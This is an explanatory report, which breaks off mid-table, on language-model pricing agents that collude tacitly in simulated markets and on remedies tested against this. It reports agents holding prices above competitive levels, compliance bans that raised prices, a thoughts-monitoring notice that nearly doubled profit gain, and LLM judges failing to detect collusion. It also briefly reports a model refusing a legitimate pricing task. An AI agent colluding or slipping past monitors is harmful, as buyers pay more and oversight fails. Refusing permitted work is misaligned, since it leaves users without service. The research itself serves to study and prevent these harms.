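# Keeping Language-Model Pricing Agents Competitive: Instructions, Training, Market Rules and Audits

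## The simulated market and how a remedy is measured

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the prices of goods and services. Some sellers have begun to use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu all use generative AI in pricing. A pricing agent here is a language model that sets a seller's price each period from its written instructions and the market history.

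In experiments, pricing agents working for rival sellers often settle on prices above the competitive level, although nobody has told them to collude and they cannot communicate. Economists call prices and profits above that level supracompetitive. Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices high without agreement or communication because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Antitrust law mostly punishes agreements, so sellers can reach cartel-like prices without doing anything it would punish. Researchers have therefore proposed remedies such as adding a line to the agent's instructions, retraining it, limiting the information it sees, imposing fines and conducting audits.

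Judging whether a remedy works requires knowing what the competitive price would have been. Riemer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that the demand function in real markets is unknown, so nobody can directly measure how far profits exceed the competitive level. In a simulated market, the experimenter writes the demand function and can calculate the excess. Much of the experimental work on language models uses the same simulated market, with small variations.

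### Two sellers and a demand formula

Calvano and colleagues used this simulated market in 2020 to study Q-learning, a kind of algorithm that learns prices by long trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer adapted it for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two sellers each offer one product. In every period, both set their prices at the same time, and a formula determines how many units each one sells. Each seller then learns both prices and its own sales and profit, but never sees the formula.

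With the standard parameters, seller 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and the expression for seller 2 is the mirror image. This is logit demand, a standard description of how buyers divide themselves among options. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures differentiation: the smaller it is, the more readily buyers switch over a small price gap. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, and the 100 is a scale factor, which one can read as the number of potential buyers. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so a seller's profit is $(p-1)q$. Fish and colleagues also multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers, and divided the results back before reporting them.

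Two prices serve as fixed points. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works through the algebra. If $s$ is a seller's share of the potential buyers, its best reply to any rival price satisfies

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s}.$$

When both sellers meet this condition, the price is 1.473. Each seller earns about 22.30 per period, and 94 of the 100 potential buyers buy something.

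The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both products would choose. That owner doesn't lose a customer who switches between the products, so the condition becomes $p = 1 + 0.25/(1-2s)$. The solution is a price of 1.925, which gives a profit of 33.75 per product and leaves 73 buyers in the market. When the price rises from 1.473 to 1.925, buyers lose about 39 per period, by the usual consumer-surplus formula for logit demand, while the two sellers together gain about 23.

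Researchers report results as positions between these two points:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{\text{average price} - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}, \qquad \text{profit gain} = \frac{\text{average profit} - 22.30}{33.75 - 22.30}.$$

Both measures are 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, but they can differ considerably in between. If two sellers both charge 1.699, halfway between those prices, the price index is 0.5 and the profit gain is 0.71, because the first increases above the competitive price add the most profit. Above the monopoly price of 1.925, the price index keeps rising past 1 while the profit gain falls.

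### Why high prices can last

At the monopoly price each seller has an obvious temptation. The demand formula shows how large it is.

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers at the competitive price | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.3 |
| Both sellers at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| A seller making its best cut against a rival at 1.925 | 1.66 | 62.2 | 41.2 |
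| The rival that stays at 1.925 | 1.925 | 21.7 | 20.1 |

In a market that lasted one period, both sellers would cut. Repetition changes the sum, because the rival can respond. Suppose the rival answers any cut by charging the competitive price for ever after. A seller that cuts earns 41.2 once and 22.3 in every later period. A seller that holds earns 33.75 throughout. Write $\delta$ for patience, also called the discount factor: the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's. Holding is at least as good as cutting when

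$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta} \geq 41.2 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \geq \frac{41.2-33.75}{41.2-22.3} \approx 0.39.$$

This threshold is low, since a firm that gave next week's profit less than two fifths of the weight of this week's would already be in serious trouble. For a more modest shared price of 1.70, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.17.

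Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove a threshold of the same form and show that it rises with the price the sellers try to hold. They assume that a seller who cuts its price goes straight down to the competitive price, which is a larger cut than would be most profitable. In the logit market, that assumption gives a threshold of only 0.21. The 0.39 figure is safer because it allows the cheating seller its most profitable cut.

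Their experiments suggest that the patience stated in the prompt affects the agents' behaviour, at least at the extremes. Two agents given a patience of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.801, while two given a patience of zero settled at 1.472, almost exactly the competitive price.

The threshold shows when high prices *can* last, but not whether they will or which of the many sustainable prices a given pair of sellers will reach. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated-game theory in general identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain, but not which of them a real learning process selects. Finding out which prices the agents reach requires running them.

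### The original experiment

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 for both sellers. In each period, an agent received a short statement of its task, the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of history. It also received its own notes from the previous period, because the model keeps no memory between calls. It then wrote its observations, revised its notes and set a price. The prompt contained nothing about collusion, retaliation or price wars, and nothing to indicate that the rival was a machine.

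The experiment compared two wordings of the task, either of which a shopkeeper could write in good faith. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first, P1, then repeated the profit goal and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent that undercutting the competitor "will typically lead to more product sold".

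Each wording was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods, and the results are averages over the last 50 periods. Both wordings led to prices and profits above the competitive level. Under P2, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit per seller was 28.6, giving a price index of 0.48 and a profit gain of 0.55. Under P1, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

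Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more product, and agents under both wordings answered yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence in P2 that states this fact therefore seems to change what the agent attends to rather than supply missing information. When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, both still priced above the competitive level, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more. So the P1 wording is profitable when both sellers use it, but a seller using it earns less than a rival using P2.

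The agents may keep prices high to avoid price wars. When their notes mentioned price wars, it was nearly always as something to avoid, and such remarks were more common under P1. But a model's stated reasons need not be what drives its output, so Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it price again. They did this with three such sentences, for each agent in all 42 runs, in each of periods 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 trials. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price. The rise was 0.058 under P2 and 0.020 under P1, as one would expect if P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead, with the same erasure of notes, lowered prices by 0.038, so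 the erasure alone cannot explain the rise.

This is good evidence that worry about price wars contributes to high prices. It is weaker evidence for the full textbook mechanism, in which a credible threat of retaliation keeps each seller from cutting its price. Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price follows its rival's. Under P1, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next period, and the estimates imply a drop of about 0.02 if the rival kept its price down. Retaliation that mild would not deter a seller who had done the calculations in the table above. A regression on ordinary price movements may miss how an agent would respond to a very large cut, so the threat could still exist. But prices may also be high partly because the agents are timid and stop exploring once they find a comfortable price. Garra's replication with another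 model adds to the doubt, because its P2 agents followed their rivals more closely than its P1 agents did, yet charged less.

A remedy that makes retaliation harder will do little against a seller that never tests a lower price.

In one variation that bears on the patience threshold, Fish and colleagues told P2-style agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without the instruction. Theory does not require a larger drop, because a preference for earlier profit only implies a patience somewhere below 1, and a patience of 0.39 is enough to sustain collusion at the monopoly price. The instruction even seems to have drawn the agents' attention to the future, since their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as those of ordinary P2 agents.

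### Newer models and the untreated baselines

The effect also appears in a newer model than GPT-4. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 condition with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. Bichler and colleagues used the same style of agent in the same logit market and again found prices close to the monopoly level. They also found much lower prices when they deployed language models in other ways, with different information and less frequent decisions, so the model and the prompt wording alone do not determine the price.

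The later sections measure remedies against three further sets of untreated agents. Garra repeated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, using 21 runs per wording. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of P1 runs and 29 percent of P2 runs, and above the monopoly level in about 5 percent of P1 runs. Garra compares the remedies with the seven runs per wording in which money amounts were unscaled.

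Riemer and colleagues worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This version is "distilled", meaning that its makers trained it to imitate the full-size model. The agents in this study kept no notes. Keppo and colleagues used a distilled version with 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a check.

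| Source | Model and condition | Runs | Periods averaged | Price | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, P2 | 21 | last 50 of 300 | 1.689 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2, P1 | 21 | last 50 of 300 | 1.79 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 7 | last 50 of 300 | 1.730 | 0.569 | not reported |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 7 | last 50 of 300 | 1.398 | −0.166 | not reported |
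| Riemer and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 20 | all 300 | 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.442 |
| Riemer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 20 | all 300 | 1.554 | 0.18 | 0.202 |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B, patient | 10 | after prices converged | 1.801 | 0.73 | not reported |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, patient | 5 | after prices converged | 2.312 | 1.86 | not reported |

Where a paper gives only prices or profits, the indices in the table are calculated with the formulas above. Keppo and colleagues report prices as percentages above the competitive price, 22 percent for the 32B model and 57 percent for GPT-5-mini. The monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price, so GPT-5-mini charged well above the monopoly price.

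The rows are not strictly comparable. Riemer and colleagues seeded the history with a first round near the competitive price, to see whether agents would stay there, and averaged over the whole run. Both choices lower their figures relative to a study that uses only the final periods. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods. A remedy is best judged against the baseline from its own study, and comparisons of remedies across studies need care even though the results are on a 0-to-1 scale.

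### What a sound test has to do

A test should report prices and profits together, because low profits can accompany high prices. If two GPT-5-mini sellers both hold their price at 2.312, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 23.9, hardly more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. The profit gain of 0.14 looks like near-perfect competition, but buyers face prices well above what a monopolist would charge. Riemer and colleagues likewise found that a compliance instruction lowered the profit gain but raised the price. Profits also understated how high prices were, to a lesser degree, with their untreated 7B model. Two sellers who steadily charged its average price of 1.669 would earn about 29.5 each, but the agents earned 27.36 because their prices were uneven, which reduces profit without helping buyers much.

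The benchmarks must be recalculated when the market changes. Adding a third identical seller to the standard formula lowers the competitive price to 1.37 and raises the monopoly price to 2.00. A price of 1.45 would then count as supracompetitive, although it is below the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. Garra recalculates the competitive price as about 1.38 for a market with a third seller that prices at random. Riemer and colleagues instead adjust quality and differentiation so that the benchmarks for three sellers are roughly the same as for two. Keppo and colleagues keep the 1.47 benchmark for markets of up to five sellers, which understates how far those prices are above the competitive level. In markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer, the competitive price is close to cost, and Bichler and colleagues define a separate index for that case.

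The model should also be able to price well without a rival, because otherwise a high price may be a mistake rather than collusion. Fish and colleagues tested five models as monopolists before choosing one. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did, and Claude 2.1 twice refused the task on ethical grounds. The 32B model of Keppo and colleagues passed a similar check, ending within about 1 percent of the best price, but the 7B model charged 2.138 on average and captured only about 72 percent of the available profit. Some of the 7B model's price elevation against a rival may therefore be pricing error, and a remedy that works on this model might be correcting that error.

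Testing a remedy on one model is not enough, because a remedy tuned to that model could easily be useless or harmful on another. P2 produced supracompetitive prices with GPT-4 but prices below the competitive level with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the plain profit instruction of Riemer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had less than half the profit gain of the 7B model. The number of runs matters too. Even with 20 runs, the 7B model's profit gain of 0.442 has a margin of error of ±0.136. A remedy tested on another 20 equally variable runs would have to lower the gain by roughly 0.2 to show a clear effect. Garra used seven runs per condition and calls the estimates exploratory.

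Finally, a price below the competitive level needs an explanation before it counts as a success. Garra's untreated P2 agents already priced below that level, so a remedy had no overpricing to correct in that condition. Garra also cautions that pushing prices below the benchmark may reflect excessive pressure and is not necessarily what a regulator should want. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to care only about the current period, and those agents charged 1.046, 29 percent below the competitive price. Even a seller with no interest in the future should charge about 1.47 against an equally short-sighted rival. At 1.046 each seller earns about 2.3 per period, a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep such an agent.

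## Telling the agent not to collude

The easiest remedy is a compliance instruction, which is text in the agent's prompt that forbids collusion or warns of antitrust monitoring. A firm can add one in minutes without access to the model's internals. But the instruction doesn't make high prices less profitable or penalize an agent that disobeys, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets the instruction and whether it complies.

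Four studies have tested such instructions. Depending on the model and the wording, prices fell almost to cost, settled at the competitive level, hardly moved, or rose above the monopoly price.

### The wording

Riemer and colleagues tested the widest range of prompts. In their basic prompt, the agent's "TOP PRIORITY" is to maximise the user's profit in the long run. To ban collusion, they add one sentence stating that it is "imperative" to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors to maintain a competitive market". A harsher version adds a warning that fines or penalties "could be catastrophic for the long-term stability of the user's business".

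Another version follows the ban with a description of cartels from Wikipedia. The description lists what a cartel must do to succeed, such as monitoring its members and punishing those who break the agreement, and explains what makes a cartel stable. Much of this would also work as advice on running a cartel, and none of it describes a competitive price.

The monitoring notices in the same study tell the agent that the government is watching its behaviour, its thoughts or both to make sure it is not colluding, but they do not directly ban collusion. Garra combined monitoring with a threat, telling agents that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". This wording defines the offence by prices rather than by any understanding between sellers, but it sets no price threshold. Keppo and colleagues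 told their agents to avoid tacit collusion without specifying how, and their paper does not include the exact wording.

The longest instruction is a written code of conduct. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested it in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. The code prohibits coordinating with competitors, holding back output to raise prices, and "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". It also directs each firm to choose the quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit" and warns of possible monitoring.

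In all four studies, every seller received the instruction, so the results do not show what happens to a firm that uses it when its rivals do not.

### Results in the standard test market

Three of the studies used the market with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925.

| Source and model | Instruction | Runs | Price without | Price with | Price index with | Profit gain with |
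|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Ban | 20 | 1.669 | 1.900 | 0.94 | 0.188 |
| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Ban and cartel description | 20 | 1.669 | 2.068 | 1.32 | 0.013 |
| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Ban and penalties | 20 | 1.669 | 1.957 | 1.07 | 0.211 |
| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Behaviour monitored | 20 | 1.669 | 1.619 | 0.32 | 0.278 |
| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Thoughts monitored | 20 | 1.669 | 1.716 | 0.54 | 0.439 |
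| Riemer and colleagues, 7B | Both monitored | 20 | 1.669 | 1.566 | 0.21 | 0.278 |
| Riemer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Ban | 20 | 1.554 | 1.474 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | Monitoring and penalties | 7 | 1.730 | 1.582 | 0.24 | not reported |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | Monitoring and penalties | 7 | 1.398 | 1.453 | −0.04 | not reported |
| Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, patient | Ban | 5 | 2.312 | 1.044 | −0.95 | not reported |
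| Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, uneven data | Ban | 5 | 2.087 | 1.444 | −0.06 | not reported |

The ban worked best on GPT-5.4. It lowered the price to the competitive level and made the runs much more alike, and the margin of error on the price fell from ±0.068 to ±0.015. Adding the cartel description or the threat of penalties had no further effect.

However, that test may make the ban look more effective than it is. Every price history in it starts near the competitive price, so an agent that responded to the ban by leaving prices alone would stay near 1.47 and look competitive. A history that started at 1.90 would show whether the model can bring its price down toward the competitive level.

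In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had no such starting point, and the ban pushed its prices too low. Two patient agents went from pricing 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, close to the unit cost of 1. The price of a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one fell from 1.999 to 1.052. Two short-sighted agents already priced at 1.046 without the ban, and priced at 1.033 with it. So the model priced near cost whenever its prompt pushed it to compete, whether or not the prompt mentioned collusion. It may be applying the textbook case of identical products, in which competition does drive the price down to cost.

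The exception was a pair in which one seller could not see its rival's past prices. That pair ended at 1.444, just below the competitive price. Perhaps sellers that can see each other's past prices undercut each other step by step until no margin is left, while a seller without that information cannot follow its rival's cuts. With five runs per condition, this is only a guess.

Garra's warning lowered prices under one prompt wording and raised them under another. Under P1, which stresses protecting profitability, the price index fell from 0.569 to 0.242, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Under P2, which mentions that undercutting sells more, the average price rose from 1.398 to 1.453, and the number of runs above the competitive price rose from two to four. The average moved towards the competitive price in both cases, from above under P1 and from below under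 P2. The warning may have prompted the agents to take the competitive price into account, or the shifts may be chance in a small sample.

The warning did affect the agents' notes, which contained language about antitrust compliance. Under P1, though, the agents still wrote approvingly of stable, profitable prices and the competitor's commitment to them. They also followed their rivals' prices no less closely than agents that had not been warned. By Garra's estimates for the later periods, a rival's price cut of 0.10 lowered the agent's next price by about 0.022 with the warning and 0.017 without it.

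The warning appears to have hardly changed how often the agents wrote about price wars in their notes. Garra counts 503 sentences about them with the warning and 1,610 without it, and takes the difference as a sign that such worries receded. But the first count appears to come from 14 runs and the second from 42, which would make about 36 sentences per run with the warning and 38 without it.

Riemer and colleagues' monitoring notices had small and uneven effects on the 7B model. A notice that the government monitored both behaviour and thoughts lowered the price by 0.103. The paper gives the margin of error on the untreated price as ±0.070 in one place and ±0.116 in another, and the drop exceeds only the smaller figure. A notice that the government monitored thoughts alone was followed by a slightly higher price.

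### Lower profits at higher prices

The 7B model's response to the ban shows how a test can go wrong. Profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.188, so a regulator who looked only at profits would conclude that one sentence had removed more than half of the collusion. The average price, meanwhile, rose to 1.900. In that same condition the two measures are

$$\text{price index} = \frac{1.900-1.473}{1.925-1.473} \approx 0.94, \qquad \text{profit gain} = \frac{24.44-22.30}{33.75-22.30} \approx 0.19.$$

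Without the ban, the price index was 0.43, so the ban raised the average price from less than halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to almost the monopoly price. Fewer people also bought, which confirms that buyers were worse off. Of the 100 potential buyers, about 87 bought something without the ban and about 70 with it, compared with 94 at the competitive price. Riemer and colleagues also call the lower profit gain a red herring.

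The rise in price is also better established than the fall in profit gain. Price rose by 0.231, which is more than the combined margin of error of about 0.20, while profit gain fell by 0.254, which is less than its combined margin of about 0.31.

The agents' average price, 1.900, was close to the monopoly price, but they earned only 24.44. Two sellers who both held steady at 1.900 would earn 33.7 each, almost the full monopoly profit, so the agents' prices must have varied a great deal. The margin of error on the price, ±0.183 over 20 runs, implies that a single run's average price typically differed from the overall mean by about 0.4, which is nearly the whole gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

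A market that splits in two would fit these figures. Suppose that both sellers charge 1.50 in half of the runs and 2.30 in the other half:

| | Price | Units per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at the lower price | 1.50 | 46.8 | 23.4 |
| Runs at the higher price | 2.30 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Average of the two | 1.90 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Reported average with the ban | 1.900 | 34.8 | 24.4 |

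Other patterns could produce similar averages. But if this one is roughly right, the ban worked in about half of the runs and pushed prices far above the monopoly price in the other half. The two groups could not be distinguished by profit, because a seller earns almost the same at 1.50 as at 2.30. The average price would also be misleading, because hardly any run would be near it. Seeing the instruction's effect would therefore require plotting the runs individually.

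With the cartel description, profit gain fell to 0.013, which would normally count as almost perfect competition. But the average price was 2.068, 40 percent above the competitive price, and only about 58 of the 100 potential buyers bought anything.

### A code of conduct in a quantity market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues study a market in which two firms make the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The firms choose quantities, and the price of each product falls as its total quantity rises. When the firms collude, they tend to divide the market, with each taking over the product it makes more cheaply.

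The study scores each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much more each firm specialises, and how much more one firm dominates each product, than at the competitive benchmark. The study included 90 runs with the code and 90 without it, across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash (three same-model and three mixed).

| Pairing | No instruction | Written code | Change |
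|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | −0.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | +0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | +0.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | −0.20 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | −0.08 |

The overall change is well within the margin of error of about ±0.31. The share of runs with the most severe score fell only from 50 to 44 percent, and total profits fell by about 4 percent. Enforced sanctions in the same market had a much larger effect. Each pairing had 15 runs per condition. If each pairing's results varied about as much as the pooled results, the margin of error on its change would be roughly ±0.75, so the improvement for Grok-4 Fast and the deterioration for GPT-5 Mini could both be due to chance.

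The score is also a problem because some specialisation is competitive. The study replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. With those numbers, a competing firm makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other, and each product sells for 63.3. The code gives an agent no way to tell how much specialisation is too much.

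Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, a division that counts as severe on the 0-to-4 scale. But the total quantity of each product is then 85, more than the 73.3 under competition, and the price is 57.5, which is below the competitive level. The score measures how firms divide production, not what buyers pay. An agent that obeyed the ban on holding back output might make more of its cheaper product, which would raise its severity score. Obedience might explain part of the GPT-5 Mini result, but checking this would require prices under each condition.

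### Why the results disagree

Only one comparison isolates the effect of the model. Riemer and colleagues gave the 7B model and GPT-5.4 the same instructions in the same market, and the ban raised prices with the 7B model but lowered them with GPT-5.4. The 7B model seems to have trouble turning instructions into suitable prices. When its only goal was to maximise demand for the user's product, it charged 1.839, which was more than when its goal was to maximise profit, although selling more requires charging less. When its goal was to minimise the average market price, it charged 1.318. Its price moved in the right direction when the goal was stated directly as a price, but not when the goal needed a step of reasoning.

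Riemer and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts made the small model less rational through context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its prompt fills with text. This may contribute to the high prices under the cartel description, which is long, but it is a poor explanation for the plain ban's effect. The ban adds 20 words and the behaviour-monitoring notice adds 22, yet the average price rose with the ban and fell with the notice, so the ban's content must matter too.

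Capability cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5 Mini responded differently in two of the studies. A ban brought its price down almost to cost in the price market, but its severity score rose in the quantity market. The experiments differ in the type of market, the wording, the sellers' costs and the measure of collusion, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. Testing whether the type of market matters would require giving the same model the same instruction in both markets and using a measure of buyers' losses that applies to each.

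Another possible explanation is that the goals conflict. Riemer and colleagues made profit the top priority in their prompts and then described the ban as "also" imperative, so an agent could reasonably put profit first. GPT-5.4 faced the same conflict and still priced competitively, so the conflict alone does not cause failure. It could still matter for weaker models, but none of these studies tested this by reversing the order of priority. Riemer and colleagues see a general reluctance to give up profit, because the 7B model kept its profit slightly positive even when told to minimise it. But with the demand goal, the same model gave up nearly all the profit above the competitive level and also charged buyers more, which looks more like incompetence than an attempt to protect profit.

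A vague standard would explain the widest range of results. The agents do not know the demand formula, so they cannot calculate the competitive price. An agent told to avoid tacit collusion might stop matching its rival, leave its price where it is, or undercut until it has no margin left. These readings lead to different prices, and prices in the experiments did vary widely. Adding a definition of a cartel does not remove the ambiguity, because it describes an organisation and not a way to set prices.

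The prompt that sets the agent's patience to zero comes closest to testing a usable rule, since it in effect tells the agent to maximise this period's profit. Under that rule, Keppo and colleagues' 32B model priced competitively, but GPT-5-mini instead priced near cost. A clear standard may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

### Business wording in the same prompt

Ordinary business language in a prompt can affect prices more than a compliance instruction does. In Garra's experiments, changing the wording from P1 to P2, with no compliance text in either, lowered the average price by 0.332, while adding the antitrust warning to P1 lowered it by 0.148. A lawyer who reviewed only the compliance paragraph would miss the wording that had the larger effect.

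The warning reduced the gap between the two wordings from 0.332 to 0.129. Garra notes that the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant, but with seven runs per wording, the test could easily miss a real gap of that size.

Business wording and compliance wording can also interact. Riemer and colleagues tried a prompt that described cooperation with the competitor as often important for profit and warned of a price war. A manager could write such a prompt without thinking of collusion. On its own, the prompt did not raise the 7B model's price, which was 1.660. When the researchers added the notice that the government monitored the agent's thoughts, the price rose to 1.764 and profit gain rose from 0.323 to 0.621. The increase in profit gain is larger than the combined margin of error, but this was one of nine combinations of prompt and notice that they tried.

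When the prompt openly ordered collusion, the notices barely lowered the price, which was 1.782 without a notice and between 1.747 and 1.768 with one. Warning the agent is therefore a weak safeguard against an owner who wants high prices.

Removing all the business language did not help. Riemer and colleagues replaced "price", "profit" and "demand" with the symbols X, Y and Z to see whether the model would optimise better without the words' associations. The 7B model then charged 2.829, close to the ceiling of 2.89 in its prompt. It had apparently relied on the ordinary meaning of the words to price sensibly.

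### Writing and testing an instruction

These results suggest that telling the agent what to do works better than only telling it what to avoid. One candidate instruction is to choose the price that earns the most this period, assuming the rival keeps its latest price. If both sellers follow that rule correctly, they end at the competitive price. The prompt should rank the rule above long-run profit and omit any business language that contradicts it. It should also omit descriptions of how cartels work, which added no benefit with GPT-5.4 and came with the 7B model's highest price under any version of the ban. These recommendations are inferences from the experiments so far, and the GPT-5-mini results show that even a rule about current profit can overshoot.

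A firm should test the instruction on the exact model and full prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test when either changes. One control group should receive an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to separate the effect of the instruction's meaning from the effect of extra text. Some price histories should start at high prices and others near the competitive level. Since a firm cannot write its rivals' prompts, some runs should also pair an instructed agent with one that lacks the instruction.

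Monitoring an agent's reasoning is no substitute for monitoring its prices. In the experiment above, where the thoughts-monitoring notice nearly doubled profit gain, the researchers also had the 7B model itself read the agents' reasoning and judge whether they were colluding. It gave "yes" an average probability of 35.8 percent without the notice and 35.9 percent with it. A 1.5B model gave 48.6 and 47.7 percent.

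Price shows overshoot more clearly than profit gain does, because a negative profit gain can mean that sellers charged too little or too much. With the symbolic prompt, the 7B model had a profit gain of −1.313 at a price of 2.829, which is very bad for buyers. If two GPT-5-mini agents both held the banned pair's average price of 1.044, their profit gain would be even lower, at about −1.76, but buyers would pay almost nothing above cost.

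Another check is whether a seller could earn more by raising its price alone. At a price of 1.044, each seller earns about 2.2 per period. A seller that raised its price to 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.044 would earn about 7.8. That increase involves no collusion, so an agent that refuses to make it is pricing badly rather than complying with competition law in any useful sense.

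## Training and steering models toward competitive pricing

Instead of instructing a model, developers can train it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and add a steering vector, a fixed direction, to the model's internal activations while it generates text.

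Researchers have tested little of this on pricing agents. One study used a steering vector, another fine-tuned a model on simple games and then had it set prices, and a third used reinforcement learning, mainly to find out whether training teaches agents to punish price cuts. None tested preference training, and none trained a model specifically to avoid collusion and then placed it among rivals without that training.

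### Building a steering vector

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues built a vector from the 7B model's own play. They looked for moments when an agent's reasoning moved the market toward higher or lower profits, and then for a consistent difference in the model's activations at those moments. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run ten two-seller markets for 300 periods each, with the plain profit prompt.
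2. Return to every period of every run and simulate ten continuations of ten periods. The average profit gain over these continuations estimates where the market was heading.
3. Discard the first two periods, which always have an outsized effect on later profits. From the rest, pick the 50 largest shifts toward collusion and the 50 largest toward competition.
4. Feed each chosen prompt and the agent's reasoning back through the model. Record the activations, averaged over the reasoning text only.
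5. Subtract the competitive average from the collusive average and scale the result to length 1.

If $h$ is the activation at one layer of the model, a list of 3,584 numbers, and $m$ is the strength of the steering, then

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{collusive}} - \bar h_{\text{competitive}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{collusive}} - \bar h_{\text{competitive}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,v.$$

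A negative $m$ pushes the model toward competition and a positive one toward collusion. Riemer and colleagues added the vector while the model was generating text, but not while it was processing the prompt. They tried four of the model's 28 layers and chose layer 18, where the correlation between strength and average price was 0.95, compared with 0.03 at layer 26.

The paper's main text describes step 3 as choosing the largest *changes* in expected profit, but its appendix describes it as choosing the periods with the highest and lowest *levels*. This matters because a period late in a high-priced run has high expected profits whatever the agent was thinking. A vector built from levels could therefore partly encode that prices are already high, rather than a decision to raise them.

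Riemer and colleagues prefer steering to retraining partly because a regulator could build or check a steering vector from a small set of examples. Finding those examples, however, takes 600,000 pricing decisions, because two agents set prices in ten continuations of ten periods from each of 3,000 starting points.

Ranking the periods by profit gain gives the same order as ranking them by profit, so this step doesn't require knowing the competitive price. Simulating the continuations does require a model of demand, and choosing the right strength requires a competitive price as a target.

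### Results at different strengths

| Strength | Price | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
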